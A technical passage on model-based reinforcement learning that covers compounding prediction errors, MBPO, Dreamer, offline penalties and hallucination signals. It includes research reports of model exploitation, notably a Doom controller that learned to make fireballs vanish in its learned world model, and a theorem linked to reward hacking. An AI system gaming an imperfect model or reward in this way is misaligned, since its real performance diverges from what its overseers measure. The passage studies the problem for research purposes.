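An error in the predicted reward changes the return by at most $\epsilon_r$ per step, or $\epsilon_r/(1-\gamma)$ over all discounted steps. An error in the predicted transition can change the return much more, because it may put the policy in a state where the remaining return differs by up to $R/(1-\gamma)$. This can happen at every step, so summing over the discounted steps adds a second factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

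A total variation of 1% corresponds to the 1% chance of leaving the true course. With perfect reward predictions, $R = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the largest possible return is 10 and the lemma gives a useful error limit of 0.9. With $\gamma = 0.997$, the largest possible return is 333 and the limit is about 1,108, which is larger than any possible error. The actual worst-case error is still large. If the real environment gives a reward of 1 at every step, and the model predicts no more rewards once a rollout has left the true course, the model predicts a return of 77 instead of 333.

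### Separating reward errors from dynamics errors

Timor and colleagues derive a related bound for environments without randomness. It has separate terms for the largest one-step error in the predicted reward, $\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}$, and in the predicted next state, $\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}$. It also uses three Lipschitz constants, which limit how much the dynamics ($L_f$), the reward ($L_r$) and the policy's action ($L_\pi$) can change with their inputs.

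Two trajectories that start together, one real and one imagined, drift apart for two reasons. The dynamics carry any existing gap forward, and the policy picks a different action because it reads a different state. With $c = 1 + L_\pi$ to cover both effects, the gap $\Delta_t$ obeys

$$\Delta_{t+1} \le c\,L_f\,\Delta_t + \varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}$$

At each step, the imagined reward is wrong by at most $\varepsilon_{\text{rew}} + c\,L_r\,\Delta_t$. Adding up these errors with discounting gives

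$$\big|J - \hat J\big| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left[\varepsilon_{\text{rew}} + \frac{\gamma\,c\,L_r}{1-\gamma\,c\,L_f}\;\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}\right]$$

where $J$ is the real return and $\hat J$ the return in the model. The bound holds only if $\gamma\,c\,L_f < 1$, which means that discounting must shrink the gap faster than the dynamics and the policy can enlarge it.

If $\gamma = 0.9$, $L_f = 0.5$ and $L_r = L_\pi = 1$, then $c$ is 2 and $\gamma\,c\,L_f$ is 0.9, so the condition holds. The coefficient of the reward error is $1/0.1 = 10$, and the coefficient of the dynamics error is $1.8/(0.1 \times 0.1) = 180$. If both one-step errors are 0.01, the return can be wrong by up to 0.1 because of the rewards and up to 1.8 because of the dynamics. The dynamics coefficient rises quickly as $\gamma\,c\,L_f$ approaches 1. Increasing $L_f$ from 0.5 to 0.55 raises it to 1,800, and above about 0.556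 the bound no longer applies.

Prediction errors can also spread through the policy when it acts in a closed loop, reacting to predicted states. If the actions are fixed in advance, $L_\pi$ is 0, and the dynamics coefficient in the example falls from 180 to about 16.

But a policy can also correct errors, which the bound ignores. Suppose a heater makes up half of a room's shortfall from 20 degrees each hour, and the room gains or loses no other heat. If the model's room is 1 degree warmer than the real one, the policy heats it less, and after an hour the difference shrinks to half a degree. The bound allows the difference to grow to 1.5 degrees, because it uses only the strength of the policy's response and not its direction.

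The bound held in all 525 configurations that Timor and colleagues checked, but it was usually loose. At the median, it was about 29 times the actual error on 375 standard control theory problems and about 286 times on 150 synthetic ones. In a few cases the actual error came within about 0.1% of the bound, so dividing the bound by 29 can underestimate the error. The bound is more useful for understanding which properties of a model matter than for predicting the error in a particular return.

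Dynamics errors also seem harder to reduce than reward errors. In another of their experiments, which used a small synthetic environment, ten times as much data cut the reward model's squared error by about 89% but the dynamics model's by only 22%. The size of this difference will vary between environments, because a reward is a single number while the next state is a list of numbers.

#### Why biased rewards don't average out

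The small coefficient for reward errors doesn't make them harmless, because the policy trains on them many times. Timor and colleagues distinguish random reward noise from bias. If each reward is too high or too low at random, with an average error of zero, the Reinforce gradient is still correct on average, and using more rollouts reduces the noise. If the reward has a systematic error $b(s,a)$, the average gradient becomes

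$$\nabla_\theta J + \nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, b(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters. The second term is the direction that most increases the total error, and it stays the same size however many rollouts the agent uses.

In the earlier thermostat example, the predicted reward for heating was 0.2 too high. If that happens every time, the average over 10,000 hours of heating is still 0.2 too high. If each prediction is instead wrong by 0.2 in a random direction, the average is typically off by about 0.002. An error that is the same for every state and action would be harmless over a fixed number of steps, since no policy could exploit it.

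A trained reward network makes mostly systematic errors. It makes the same mistake each time it is given the same state and action, until training on new data corrects it.

### MBPO's short branches

MBPO limits both the growth of prediction errors and the policy's ability to exploit them. Its model is an ensemble of neural networks, each trained on a different random resample of the real data. Each network predicts a mean and a variance for the next state and reward. The variance represents noise in the outcomes, while disagreement between the networks reflects a lack of data. At every imagined step, MBPO picks one network at random, so a policy can't rely on an error that only one network makes.

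MBPO starts each rollout from a state sampled from the replay buffer, as Dreamer does, and runs the current policy in the model for $k$ steps. Janner and colleagues call these branched rollouts. Some earlier agents started every rollout at the beginning of an episode, so learning about step 800 required 800 steps of prediction. MBPO can branch from a real state at step 800. The imagined transitions go into a separate buffer, which is used to make 20 to 40 policy updates per real step with SAC, the model-free algorithm also used as a baseline for DayDreamer.

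#### Choosing the length

Branching has a cost of its own, because an older policy collected the starting states. Let $\epsilon_\pi$ measure how far the current policy differs from that older one, and let $\epsilon_m$ be the model's one-step error under the current policy. With its terms collected, the bound that Janner and colleagues use to justify branching is

$$\eta \ge \eta_{\text{branch}} - \frac{2r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\left[\frac{\gamma^k\,\epsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma} + k\,\epsilon_m\right]$$

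where $\eta$ is the policy's real return, $\eta_{\text{branch}}$ its return under branched rollouts and $r_{\max}$ the largest reward. Longer branches reduce the first term in the brackets, since the rollout moves further from the old policy's behaviour, but they increase the second. Going from $k$ to $k+1$ steps lowers the first by $\gamma^k\epsilon_\pi$ and raises the second by $\epsilon_m$. Another step therefore improves the bound as long as

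$$\gamma^k\,\epsilon_\pi > \epsilon_m$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon_\pi = 0.1$, the best rollout length is 11 steps if the model's error is 0.09 and 69 steps if it is 0.05. If the error is above 0.1, the best length is zero.

This also explains why the first version of the analysis advised against using the model. Janner and colleagues had assumed that the error under a new policy could be as large as the error on the old data plus $2\epsilon_\pi$. That sum is always greater than $\epsilon_\pi$, which ruled out even a one-step rollout. They then measured how a model's error rises as the policy moves away from the model's training data. The error rose more slowly when the model had trained on more data, so short rollouts could be worthwhile.

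The bound is too loose to set an exact rollout length. In the 11-step example, it allows the real return to fall short by about 1,990 times the largest reward, although no return can exceed 100 times the largest reward.

#### Results

On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 real steps as SAC did after 3 million. It learned Hopper, a one-legged robot, from the equivalent of 14 minutes of real time, and the two-legged Walker2d from 40 minutes. Its final performance was similar to that of the best model-free agents.

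Janner and colleagues also gave SAC as many updates per real step as MBPO, but no model data, which is a version of the test missing from the Atari comparisons. On Hopper, SAC learned only slightly faster with the extra updates and did not match MBPO. Extra updates on replayed data were therefore not enough to explain why MBPO needed fewer real steps on this task.

The best schedule on Hopper lengthened the rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training, but keeping them at a single step preserved much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps were accurate enough to learn from but gave worse results than shorter ones, and at 500 steps the predictions were too inaccurate for effective learning. When the researchers replayed the actions of a 450-step hopping sequence in the model 1,000 times, the predictions spread further apart as the sequence went on and lost the rhythm of the hops.

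The success of single steps suggests that much of MBPO's advantage comes from trying new actions in states the agent has really visited, which replay can't do and which doesn't require long predictions. The policies did not seem to exploit the model either. On Hopper, returns in the model and in the real environment were highly correlated, and across the tasks the model tended to underestimate returns. (The Doom agent in the next section did exploit its model.)

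### How Dreamer handles the distant future

Dreamer and MBPO both use a critic to estimate the rewards beyond the end of a rollout, so the long-range error comes from the value estimate rather than the predicted states.

Suppose a DreamerV3 agent earns the same reward at every step forever. With its usual settings, the 15 predicted rewards make up only about 3% of the lambda-return at the start of a rollout. The critic supplies the other 97%, so the agent never has to predict 333 states in a row.

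The critic can be wrong too, and its errors spread from one estimate to the next. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, split the target for a rollout of length $H$ into two parts:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1}\gamma^j\,\hat r_{t+j+1} \;+\; \gamma^H\, Q(\hat h_{t+H}, \hat a_{t+H})$$

The sum contains the imagined rewards, and $Q$ is the critic's value for the history $\hat h$ and action $\hat a$ at the end of the rollout. Ni and colleagues expect the imagined rewards to have less bias if the model generalises well, while the critic tends to overestimate actions missing from the data. A longer rollout gives less weight to the critic but gives dynamics errors more steps to grow, so a short rollout is not necessarily safer.

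This matters most in offline learning, where the agent has only a fixed dataset and no new experience can correct the critic.

Ni and colleagues built an offline agent, NEUBAY, that uses 100 models and no fixed limit on rollout length. It stops a rollout when the models disagree more than they do on any recorded transition. In 21 of 23 tasks with 1,000-step episodes, a quarter of the rollouts were at least 64 to 512 steps long, depending on the task. Lowering the cut-off from the maximum disagreement to the 90th percentile stopped rollouts earlier and reduced the average score on 12 walking and running datasets from 80.1 to 22.5. The critic's values also rose far above the returns the agent achieved.

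For rollouts this long, NEUBAY also needed layer normalization, which rescales the network's internal features to a fixed size at each step and limits how far the predicted state can move. In a test without it, predicted states began to diverge after about 10 steps.

NEUBAY set the best score on 7 of 33 datasets, but on average it trailed the best methods that avoid unfamiliar actions. The gap was small on the walking and running tasks (80.1 against 83.6) and large on a set of mazes (28.8 against 64.9). Ni and colleagues tuned two settings per dataset by testing policies in the true environment, which is common practice but impossible in a truly offline application.

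### When a single imagined step does harm

Janner and colleagues tested MBPO on tasks from OpenAI Gym. *Stealing That Free Lunch* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2024) repeated the comparison with SAC on six Gym tasks and 15 from the DeepMind Control Suite, which has similar simulated robots and uses the same physics engine. MBPO again beat SAC on Gym, but it generally did worse than SAC on the Control Suite, and on six of the 15 tasks there it never improved on a random policy. ALM, an agent that trains its policy in a latent model, failed in the same way.

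Compounding error can't explain this, because the MBPO rollouts in these experiments were one step long. The model was inaccurate even for single steps, with errors larger than the target itself on the two Hopper tasks. On a task where a humanoid has to stand up, even a small share of imagined data severely reduced the return. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil tried 174 combinations of settings, and none worked consistently.

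They then replaced the learned model with the simulator. With perfect predictions, MBPO improved on tasks where it had previously learned nothing, but on four of the six tasks tested it still did not consistently learn faster than SAC. They concluded that the gap was fundamental to this kind of agent, but exempted DreamerV3, which performs very well on the same suite.

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil's own follow-up, *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (2025), undermines much of that conclusion. It examines seven tasks on which MBPO had failed and traces most of the problem to two details of MBPO's model.

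One problem was the difference in scale between rewards and states. MBPO's networks learn to predict the next state and the reward with a single loss. In the Control Suite, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the loss gave them too little weight relative to the state. On the standing task, the model predicted rewards near zero even when the real ones were much higher. Imagined data made up 95% of each training batch, so the critic learned to assign low values to all of the policy's actions.

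The networks also predicted the change in the state instead of the next state. This often helps when states change slowly, but on the standing task it made the predictions much more uncertain.

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil rescaled the targets and had the networks predict the next state directly. Neither change was enough by itself, but with both, MBPO beat SAC on five of the seven tasks and kept its strong results on Gym. It still failed on the two Hopper tasks, though removing a contact sensor, whose readings jump abruptly, let it match SAC on one of them.

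These results are hard to reconcile with the perfect-model test, in which even exact predictions often gave no advantage over SAC, though the two experiments used partly different tasks. The results do show that the original failures were not inherent in learning from imagined transitions.

Measures of disagreement within an ensemble don't detect an error that every network shares. This probably explains why M2AC and MACURA, two later variants of MBPO, failed on the standing task until they received the same repair. Both use the model's uncertainty to filter out doubtful imagined data, but networks trained with the same badly scaled loss can all underestimate the reward.

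### Longer rollouts in 2026

Researchers have several ways to slow the growth of errors, but according to *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), none eliminates it. One is to train the model on its own predictions. In SkyJEPA, Rao and colleagues compare 20 consecutive predictions with what really happened, so the training covers a full second of flight. They credit predicting in a latent space with reducing the errors. But their latent model still feeds each prediction back into itself, so the multi-step training may deserve some of the credit. (Dreamer 4 instead adds noise to the frames its model reads.)

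A better model can make longer rollouts worthwhile. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) trains robot policies that take images and instructions as input. Within the range tested, longer imagined rollouts produced better policies. The paper suggests this is because the policy gets a reward only for success, and a longer rollout is more likely to reach success from an early starting point. The paper also compares three latent models by replaying 100 recorded actions in each. Their images looked similar at first, but by the last step those from one older design were severely corrupted, while those from the new model, which was trained specifically for long rollouts, had degraded less.

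Errors can also persist without growing. *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026) inserted a false fact into the state of a model that predicts in text. When the model fed each predicted state into the next prediction, the false fact persisted in later predictions. Its effect faded in a version that reasoned about the intermediate steps without feeding predicted states back in. That version was also more accurate over long horizons with the same data and base model. But a policy trained inside a model needs predicted states to react to, so it can't skip them.

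A rollout can also fail if the model stops using what it has already seen. Tirmazi (2026), in *Context Compaction for World Models*, tested this in a grid of 64 randomly generated game rooms. An observer walks from room to room, often returning to one it has visited, and the model has to reproduce that room. To distinguish memory from good guessing, Tirmazi replaces all but the last five steps of the model's history with history from another world and measures the change in accuracy. The change is zero if the model doesn't use the older history.

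Tirmazi trained four small transformers, each with about 14 million parameters. Given a condensed history of true frames, they showed differences of 0.37 to 0.50. In a second test, the history contained the true frame from the first visit to a room but the model's own predictions from later visits. For two of the designs, the difference was still 0.28 to 0.42. For the other two, whose lower layers use only the two most recent steps, it fell to 0.09 or less, and it was at most 0.14 even when the observer returned after only eight steps.

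Tirmazi did not establish why the restricted lower layers have this effect, and the result comes from one simple world. He also did not train a policy in these models. But a policy trained in one of the failing designs would encounter rooms that changed between visits, so it would gain little from remembering where anything was.

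## The learned Doom game: policies that succeed in imagination and fail in reality

Researchers call it model exploitation when a policy scores well in a learned model because of the model's errors and then does badly in the real environment. *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) reports a clear case in which a controller survived almost to the time limit in a learned copy of a level from the video game Doom, but did no better than random play in the real game.

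### Building the learned game

In the level, called Take Cover, monsters on the far side of a room shoot fireballs at the player, who can move left, move right or stay put. The score is the number of time steps the player survives. An episode lasts at most 2,100 steps, about a minute, and an agent solves the task if it averages more than 750 steps over 100 consecutive episodes.

Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 episodes of random play and used them to train an image compressor, which turns each frame into a list of 64 numbers, $z$. They then trained a recurrent network to predict the next $z$, and whether the player is about to die, from the current $z$, the action and a running memory. The network outputs a mixture of five bell curves instead of a single guess, so it can represent separate possibilities, such as a monster firing or not firing. The learned game runs entirely on $z$ and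 the network's memory, and draws no images.

The controller has 1,088 parameters, compared with about 6.1 million in the model. It computes a weighted sum of $z$ and the memory, and the result determines how the player moves. An evolutionary algorithm chose the weights. In each generation, 64 versions of the controller each played the learned game 16 times, and the algorithm moved towards the versions that survived longest. This method needs no critic, but its imagined rollouts must cover whole episodes of up to 2,100 steps, while DreamerV3's cover 15 steps.

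The setup closes the acting and learning loops but leaves the data loop open, because all the real data came from random play before the controller existed. For harder tasks, Ha and Schmidhuber proposed collecting new data with the improved controller, retraining the world model and controller on it, and repeating.

The best controller averaged 959 steps over 1,024 games in the learned model. In the real game, where it had never trained, it averaged 1,092 steps over 100 episodes, well above the 750 needed to solve the task and the previous leaderboard best of 820. It transferred this well even though the model did not keep track of the number of monsters.

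The result shows that a policy can transfer from a learned game to the real one, but not that training in imagination reduced the amount of real experience needed. Ha and Schmidhuber trained the world model on 10,000 episodes of random play, or roughly 2.1 million real steps at about 210 steps per episode, and did not train a controller in the real game for comparison.

*World Models* also describes a car racing experiment in which the controller trained only in the real game, with the model's latent state and memory as inputs. It scored 906 points on average, compared with 632 when it received only the latent state of the current frame. The memory helps because it contains information about what is likely to happen next, so a world model can improve a policy that never trains inside it.

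### How a controller cheated

In early experiments with the learned Doom game, the controller learned to move in a way that, in some episodes, kept the monsters from shooting any fireballs. It could also move in a way that made a fireball vanish as it began to form, but neither behavior works in the real game.

Ha and Schmidhuber give two explanations for why a controller can succeed in the model and fail in the real game. First, the model learned from random play, so its predictions are unreliable in situations that random play rarely reaches, and a controller can do well in the model by seeking out those situations. Second, the controller reads the model's memory, which is like letting a player see the game engine's internal variables. This makes it easier to find movements that put the memory into a state where no fireballs appear.

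DreamerV3's policy also takes its model's memory as input. But it keeps playing the real game during training, so if it learned a trick like this, new recordings would soon show fireballs that did not vanish.

### More randomness, fewer tricks

A setting called the temperature, $\tau$, controls how random the learned game is. The model gives each of its bell curves a probability $p_i$. In the usual version of this method, sampling at temperature $\tau$ changes the probabilities to

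$$p_i(\tau) = \frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

and a higher temperature also widens the curves. Suppose there are only two possibilities, and the model gives a 10% chance that a monster fires. At a temperature of 1, the chance stays at 10%. It rises to 13% at 1.15 and 16% at 1.3. It falls to 1.2% at 0.5, and at 0.1 it is about one in 3.5 billion.

Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and then tested them in the real game. The table gives the average number of steps survived, with standard deviations.

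| Temperature | Learned game | Real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 |

At a temperature of 0.1, the monsters in the learned game never fire, whatever the player does. Almost any controller gets a nearly perfect score, so evolution does not select for controllers that dodge.

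Raising the temperature makes the fireballs reappear. It also makes cheating less reliable, because a trick that depends on steering the memory into a particular state fails when the next state varies between attempts. The controller has to find movements, such as dodging, that work across many possible futures.

With too much randomness, fireballs follow erratic paths and the player sometimes dies for no visible reason. Survival then depends more on luck, which makes it harder for evolution to select the better controllers. The controller trained at a temperature of 1.3 only just solved the task. However, its results varied much less than those of the controller trained at 1.15, and Ha and Schmidhuber describe its strategy as less risky.

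Scores in the learned game fall steadily as the temperature rises, while scores in the real game peak at 1.15. Someone who chose a controller by its score in the learned game would have picked the worst of the five. Finding a good temperature therefore requires tests in the real game.

### Wrong values and wrong rankings

A gap between imagined and real scores does not always matter. Suppose policy A survives 1,000 steps in the real game and policy B survives 600. If the model predicts 1,500 and 1,100, both predictions are 500 too high, but training still selects A. The error would matter only if someone used the predictions to check whether B passes the 750-step threshold.

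Now suppose the model predicts 900 steps for A and 1,100 for B. The average error falls from 500 steps to 300, but training selects the wrong policy.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) turns this distinction into a definition. Let $J(\pi)$ be a policy's real return and $\hat J(\pi)$ its return in the model. The model is exploitable, for a given task and set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

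$$J(\pi) > J(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad \hat J(\pi') > \hat J(\pi)$$

The thermostat model that ignored the heater meets this definition, because it ranked never heating above the best rule.

The definition does not cover every useless model. If the monsters in a learned model never fire, all policies get the same return. A worse policy then never scores higher than a better one, so the model is not exploitable in this sense, but a policy can't learn anything from it. The paper calls such models trivial.

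#### Why some reversal almost always exists

The paper proves that exploitation is nearly unavoidable if the set of policies contains an open subset, meaning that it includes some policy and every other policy with close enough action probabilities. On such a set, a model is exploitable unless it is trivial, the real environment is trivial, or every pair of policies is ranked the same way in both.

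The proof compares the gradient of the real return with the gradient of the return in the model. Whenever the two point in different directions, some small change to the policy raises one return and lowers the other, so the policies before and after the change form a reversed pair.

For example, a policy might have two adjustable settings. In reality, raising the first by a small amount raises the return by the same amount, and the second has no effect. The model is right about the first setting but wrongly gives the second a tenth of the first one's effect. If the first setting is raised by 0.001 and the second is lowered by 0.02, the real return rises by 0.001, but the model predicts that it falls by 0.001 (0.001 − 0.002 = −0.001).

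To avoid a reversal, the two gradients must point in the same direction everywhere. The paper shows that all policies must then have the same ranking in the model and the environment. Restricting the set to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't help, because those sets also contain open subsets.

The theorem is closely related to an earlier result on *reward hacking*, in which a policy does well on an imperfect reward function but badly on the intended one. If an agent is limited to a finite list of policies, mild conditions guarantee that an imperfect but useful reward function exists that causes no reversals. The paper finds that the same conditions do not guarantee that such a world model exists.

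#### Why training may not find it

The theorem proves that a reversed pair exists, but training does not search for one. It usually makes small changes that raise the predicted return. In the example with two settings, following the model's gradient raises both settings, the second by a tenth as much as the first. The model is correct about the first setting, so raising it improves the real return as predicted. The model's error only causes a wasted adjustment to the second setting.

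Reversals can also be tiny. A model that ranks a policy that survives 999 steps above one that survives 1,000 is exploitable by definition, but such a small error would rarely matter. A large reversal matters in practice only if training reaches it, which depends on the starting policy, how much it is trained and the data used to train the model.

### The safe horizon

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* introduces a tolerance, $\varepsilon$, to exclude small reversals. A reversal counts only if one policy's return is higher by more than $\varepsilon$ in the real environment and the other's is higher by more than $\varepsilon$ in the model. The model must then be wrong by more than $\varepsilon$ about the return of at least one of the two policies. A tight version of the simulation lemma limits the error in any policy's return, so it also rules out large reversals.

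Let $\delta$ be the model's largest one-step error, measured in total variation as before, and let all rewards lie between 0 and 1. No reversal larger than $\varepsilon$ is possible as long as the effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is at most

$$H(\varepsilon, \delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

For a tolerance of 1 and a model error of 0.01, the square root is 20 and the safe horizon is (2 + 20)/2 = 11 steps. That corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.91.

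With a tolerance of 1, the formula simplifies to $1 + 1/\sqrt{\delta}$, so a horizon ten times as long requires an error about a hundred times smaller. DreamerV3's effective horizon of 333 steps would require a model error of about 0.000009.

That comparison somewhat overstates the difficulty of long horizons, because a tolerance of 1 is 9% of the largest possible return over 11 steps but only 0.3% over 333. With a tolerance of 10% of the largest return, the 333-step horizon would require an error of about 0.0003, which is less extreme but still very strict.

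The formula is exact in the worst case. For example, a robot on a ledge might earn 1 point for each step it stays there. One action is safe, and the other has a 1% chance of making the robot fall, after which it earns nothing. The model swaps the effects of the two actions, so each predicted probability is off by only 0.01. With an effective horizon of 11 steps, the real returns are 11 for the safe action and 10 for the risky one. With a horizon of 333 steps, they are 333 and 77. The model reverses the returns in both cases. Planning with a model that is 99% right about every step can therefore produce a policy that earns less than a quarter of the best return.

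The theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions, but DreamerV3's memory consists of continuous values. It also assumes that the model's rewards are correct, though most world models have to learn them. The error $\delta$ is the largest over all states and actions, including ones that no sensible policy would try, so ordinary recordings are not enough to measure it. A horizon above the limit means only that some model with that error could cause a large reversal, so the formula is not evidence that DreamerV3 exploits its models. In the ledge example, the robot would fall the first time it tried the action that looks best in the model, which would reveal the error.

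### How large the gaps are in practice

The measured gap between a policy's performance in the learned model and in the real environment varies widely. In the Doom experiment, the controller trained at the lowest temperature survived almost eleven times as long in the learned game as in the real one. MBPO's model, by contrast, tended to underestimate returns.

In *Dream-MPC*, Jonathan Spieler and Sven Behnke compared predicted and actual returns on Acrobot Swingup, a task in which an agent must swing up a two-part pendulum. They tested three trained agents for ten episodes each and found that the predictions were close to the actual returns. They suggest that the 15-step planning horizon was short enough to keep predictions accurate, and that replanning at every step corrected some errors. They caution that models of other environments may be less accurate.

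A small gap between the chosen policy's performance in imagination and in reality is good evidence that the policy does not rely on the model's mistakes. It can't show that the model ranked all the alternatives correctly, because an agent never tries a good policy that its model undervalues.

*Dream-MPC* also examines a harder task, in which a simulated dog has to run. TD-MPC2, an agent that plans at decision time with a latent model, overestimated the value of its behaviour early in training and underestimated it at the end. Spieler and Behnke then had a version of TD-MPC2 trained without its planner estimate the value of a much better policy from another agent. Its estimates were far too low and nearly the same for every episode, good or bad. Values that are all the same can't guide a policy towards better behaviour, though low values alone would have been harmless.

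Disagreement within an ensemble can be a warning sign in such cases. The other agent, BMPC, had five value networks in this test, and episodes in which they disagreed more had much lower returns. The rank correlation was −0.93 when the policy acted alone and −0.80 with Dream-MPC's planner. Disagreement was a weaker sign of the size of the value error, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.46 respectively.

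### Penalising the unknown

MBPO's ensemble makes exploitation harder, and disagreement between its networks reflects a lack of data. *MOPO* (2020) introduced a method that turns this disagreement into a penalty. MOPO is an offline version of MBPO. It trains an ensemble once on a fixed dataset, and then trains a policy on imagined rollouts with the reward

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a)$$

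where $\hat r$ is the predicted reward, $u$ measures uncertainty and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. According to *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024), the aim is for a policy's return in the penalised model to be a lower bound on its real return. This requires $u$ to be at least as large as the model's true error, and in practice MOPO relies on a heuristic estimate from the ensemble.

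*MOPO* proves that, if the uncertainty estimate is good, the learned policy does about as well as any policy that stays where uncertainty is small. This guarantee is therefore weak if every good policy passes through situations that the dataset doesn't cover well.

MOReL, another offline method from 2020, changes the dynamics rather than only the reward. According to *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, highly uncertain transitions lead to an absorbing state, which the policy can never leave. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* groups the two methods because both discourage a policy from leaving the region the data cover.

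In the thermostat example, a penalty for unfamiliar combinations rules out a disastrous rule but also rules out the best one. Suppose the penalty is 2 points for each hour with a combination of temperature and heater setting that the recordings lack. In the model that ignores the heater, the never-heat rule leaves the heater off at 18 degrees four times in twelve hours, so its imagined return falls from −12 to −20. The recorded rule stays at −16, so the thermostat keeps it and avoids the disaster. In the correct model, the best rule heats at 19 degrees and lets the room cool from 21. Neither combination is in the recordings, so the rule incurs eight penalties, its return falls from −12 to −28, and the thermostat again keeps the recorded rule.

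*Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applies the same penalty to robots, with PPO as the learning algorithm. The penalty allows the policy to move cautiously beyond the recorded behaviour. (Dreamer 4, discussed next, instead keeps its policy close to that behaviour directly.)

Penalties can also lower scores. When Dream-MPC compares plans, it subtracts a small penalty for disagreement among value networks. Removing this penalty lowered its average score slightly on three of four tasks but raised it on the fourth, a button-pressing task. When Spieler and Behnke added the penalty to TD-MPC2's planner without retraining the agent, the agent's score fell from 5,037 to 399 on a task in which a humanoid reaches for a point with its hand.

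A related approach is to filter out doubtful imagined experience. According to *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a strict threshold discards useful experience, while a loose one admits states that the model can't predict. The survey treats the share of imagined experience that a filter accepts as part of an experiment's result. This is sensible, since a policy can look safe simply because it learned almost nothing new after filtering.

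### The edge of reach

Some failures that look like model exploitation have a different cause. In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) replaced the learned model in offline agents such as MOPO with the true dynamics. The agents failed completely on most of the environments tested, which suggests that model errors were not the only problem.

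The cause is the way these agents combine short rollouts with a critic. Each rollout starts from a recorded state and stops after $k$ steps. Training updates the critic's value for each state in the rollout except the last, using the value of the next state. Some states can be reached only on the last step, whatever the policy does. Training never corrects the critic's values for these states, even though it uses them to update the values of other states.

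Suppose the thermostat uses one-step rollouts in a perfect model, starting from the recorded temperatures of 18, 19 and 20 degrees. Heating at 19 correctly leads to 21, but no rollout starts at 21. If the untrained critic gives 21 degrees a value of +50, heating at 19 appears to be worth −2 + 0.9 × 50 = 43, although no return in this task can be positive. The error then spreads to 20 degrees, from which the room can cool to 19, so that 20 appears to be worth −1 + 0.9 × 43 = 37.7. With two-step rollouts, training can correct the value at 21, but heating twice from 19 leads to 23, where the value remains uncorrected.

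With a neural network, raising the value at 19 degrees may also raise the value at 21, so the error can grow without limit, as in van Hasselt and colleagues' two-state example. The policy makes the error worse by choosing actions that lead to the most overestimated states.

Sims and colleagues checked the predicted rewards to see which problem was responsible on standard robot tasks. Model exploitation could explain the critic's enormous values only if the rewards in the rollouts were around 100 million, but they stayed below 10 and were no larger than the true rewards. In a simple test environment, correcting only the values of the edge-of-reach states fixed training.

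This changes the interpretation of MOPO's success. Its penalty discourages the policy from visiting uncertain states, many of which are probably also at the edge of reach. Sims and colleagues conclude that such penalties mostly solved the edge-of-reach problem by accident. This benefit disappears as models improve, because a perfect model has no uncertainty to penalise. Their own method, RAVL, instead makes the critic's values pessimistic, and still works when the dynamics model is perfect.

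DreamerV3's rollouts also end with a critic's estimate. But if the critic overrates an unfamiliar state, the policy will try to reach that state in the real environment, and later rollouts can then start there and correct the estimate. Edge-of-reach errors are therefore mainly a problem for offline agents.

### Finding and repairing hallucinated states

Researchers increasingly borrow the word "hallucination" from language models for predictions that look plausible but depart from the real dynamics. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, argue that such errors come mainly from gaps in the training data. They trained a model with 350 million parameters, based on Dreamer 4's design, on 200 simulated control tasks, and they distinguish three kinds of failure:

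- In perceptual hallucination, the image compressor already gets the scene wrong. For example, it may replace the walls of an unfamiliar maze with those of a maze from the training data.
- In action marginalisation, the model largely ignores the action, as the faulty thermostat model ignored the heater.
- In scene divergence, the rollout reaches something physically impossible, such as a Pong ball that teleports back into play after a point.

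To test whether a model ignores actions, Hansen and Wang shuffle the recorded actions and measure how much the prediction error grows. This test would have exposed the faulty thermostat model without new recordings, because that model's predictions stay equally accurate when the heater settings are shuffled, while the correct model's get worse.

They also developed three warning signals that a model can compute as it runs, without access to the real outcome. The first measures how much a predicted latent state changes when it is decoded into an image and encoded again. The second measures how much the prediction shifts while the model is removing noise from it. The third compares several predictions made from different random noise. They divided all three by the amount of motion in the scene, because busy scenes raise the signals even when the model is accurate.

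On about 9,000 test sequences, each signal had a rank correlation of roughly −0.8 with the quality of the predicted video. The signals also distinguished tasks on which the model ignored actions from other tasks, with scores of 0.87 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They scored 0.92 to 0.94 for scene divergence, but the amount of motion alone scored 0.93, so the new signals add very little there.

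Such a signal can miss errors that the model makes with confidence. In the Doom model at a temperature of 0.1, different random draws would presumably all show no monster firing. The signal can also raise false alarms, because predictions of a monster's next shot should differ if the shot is random.

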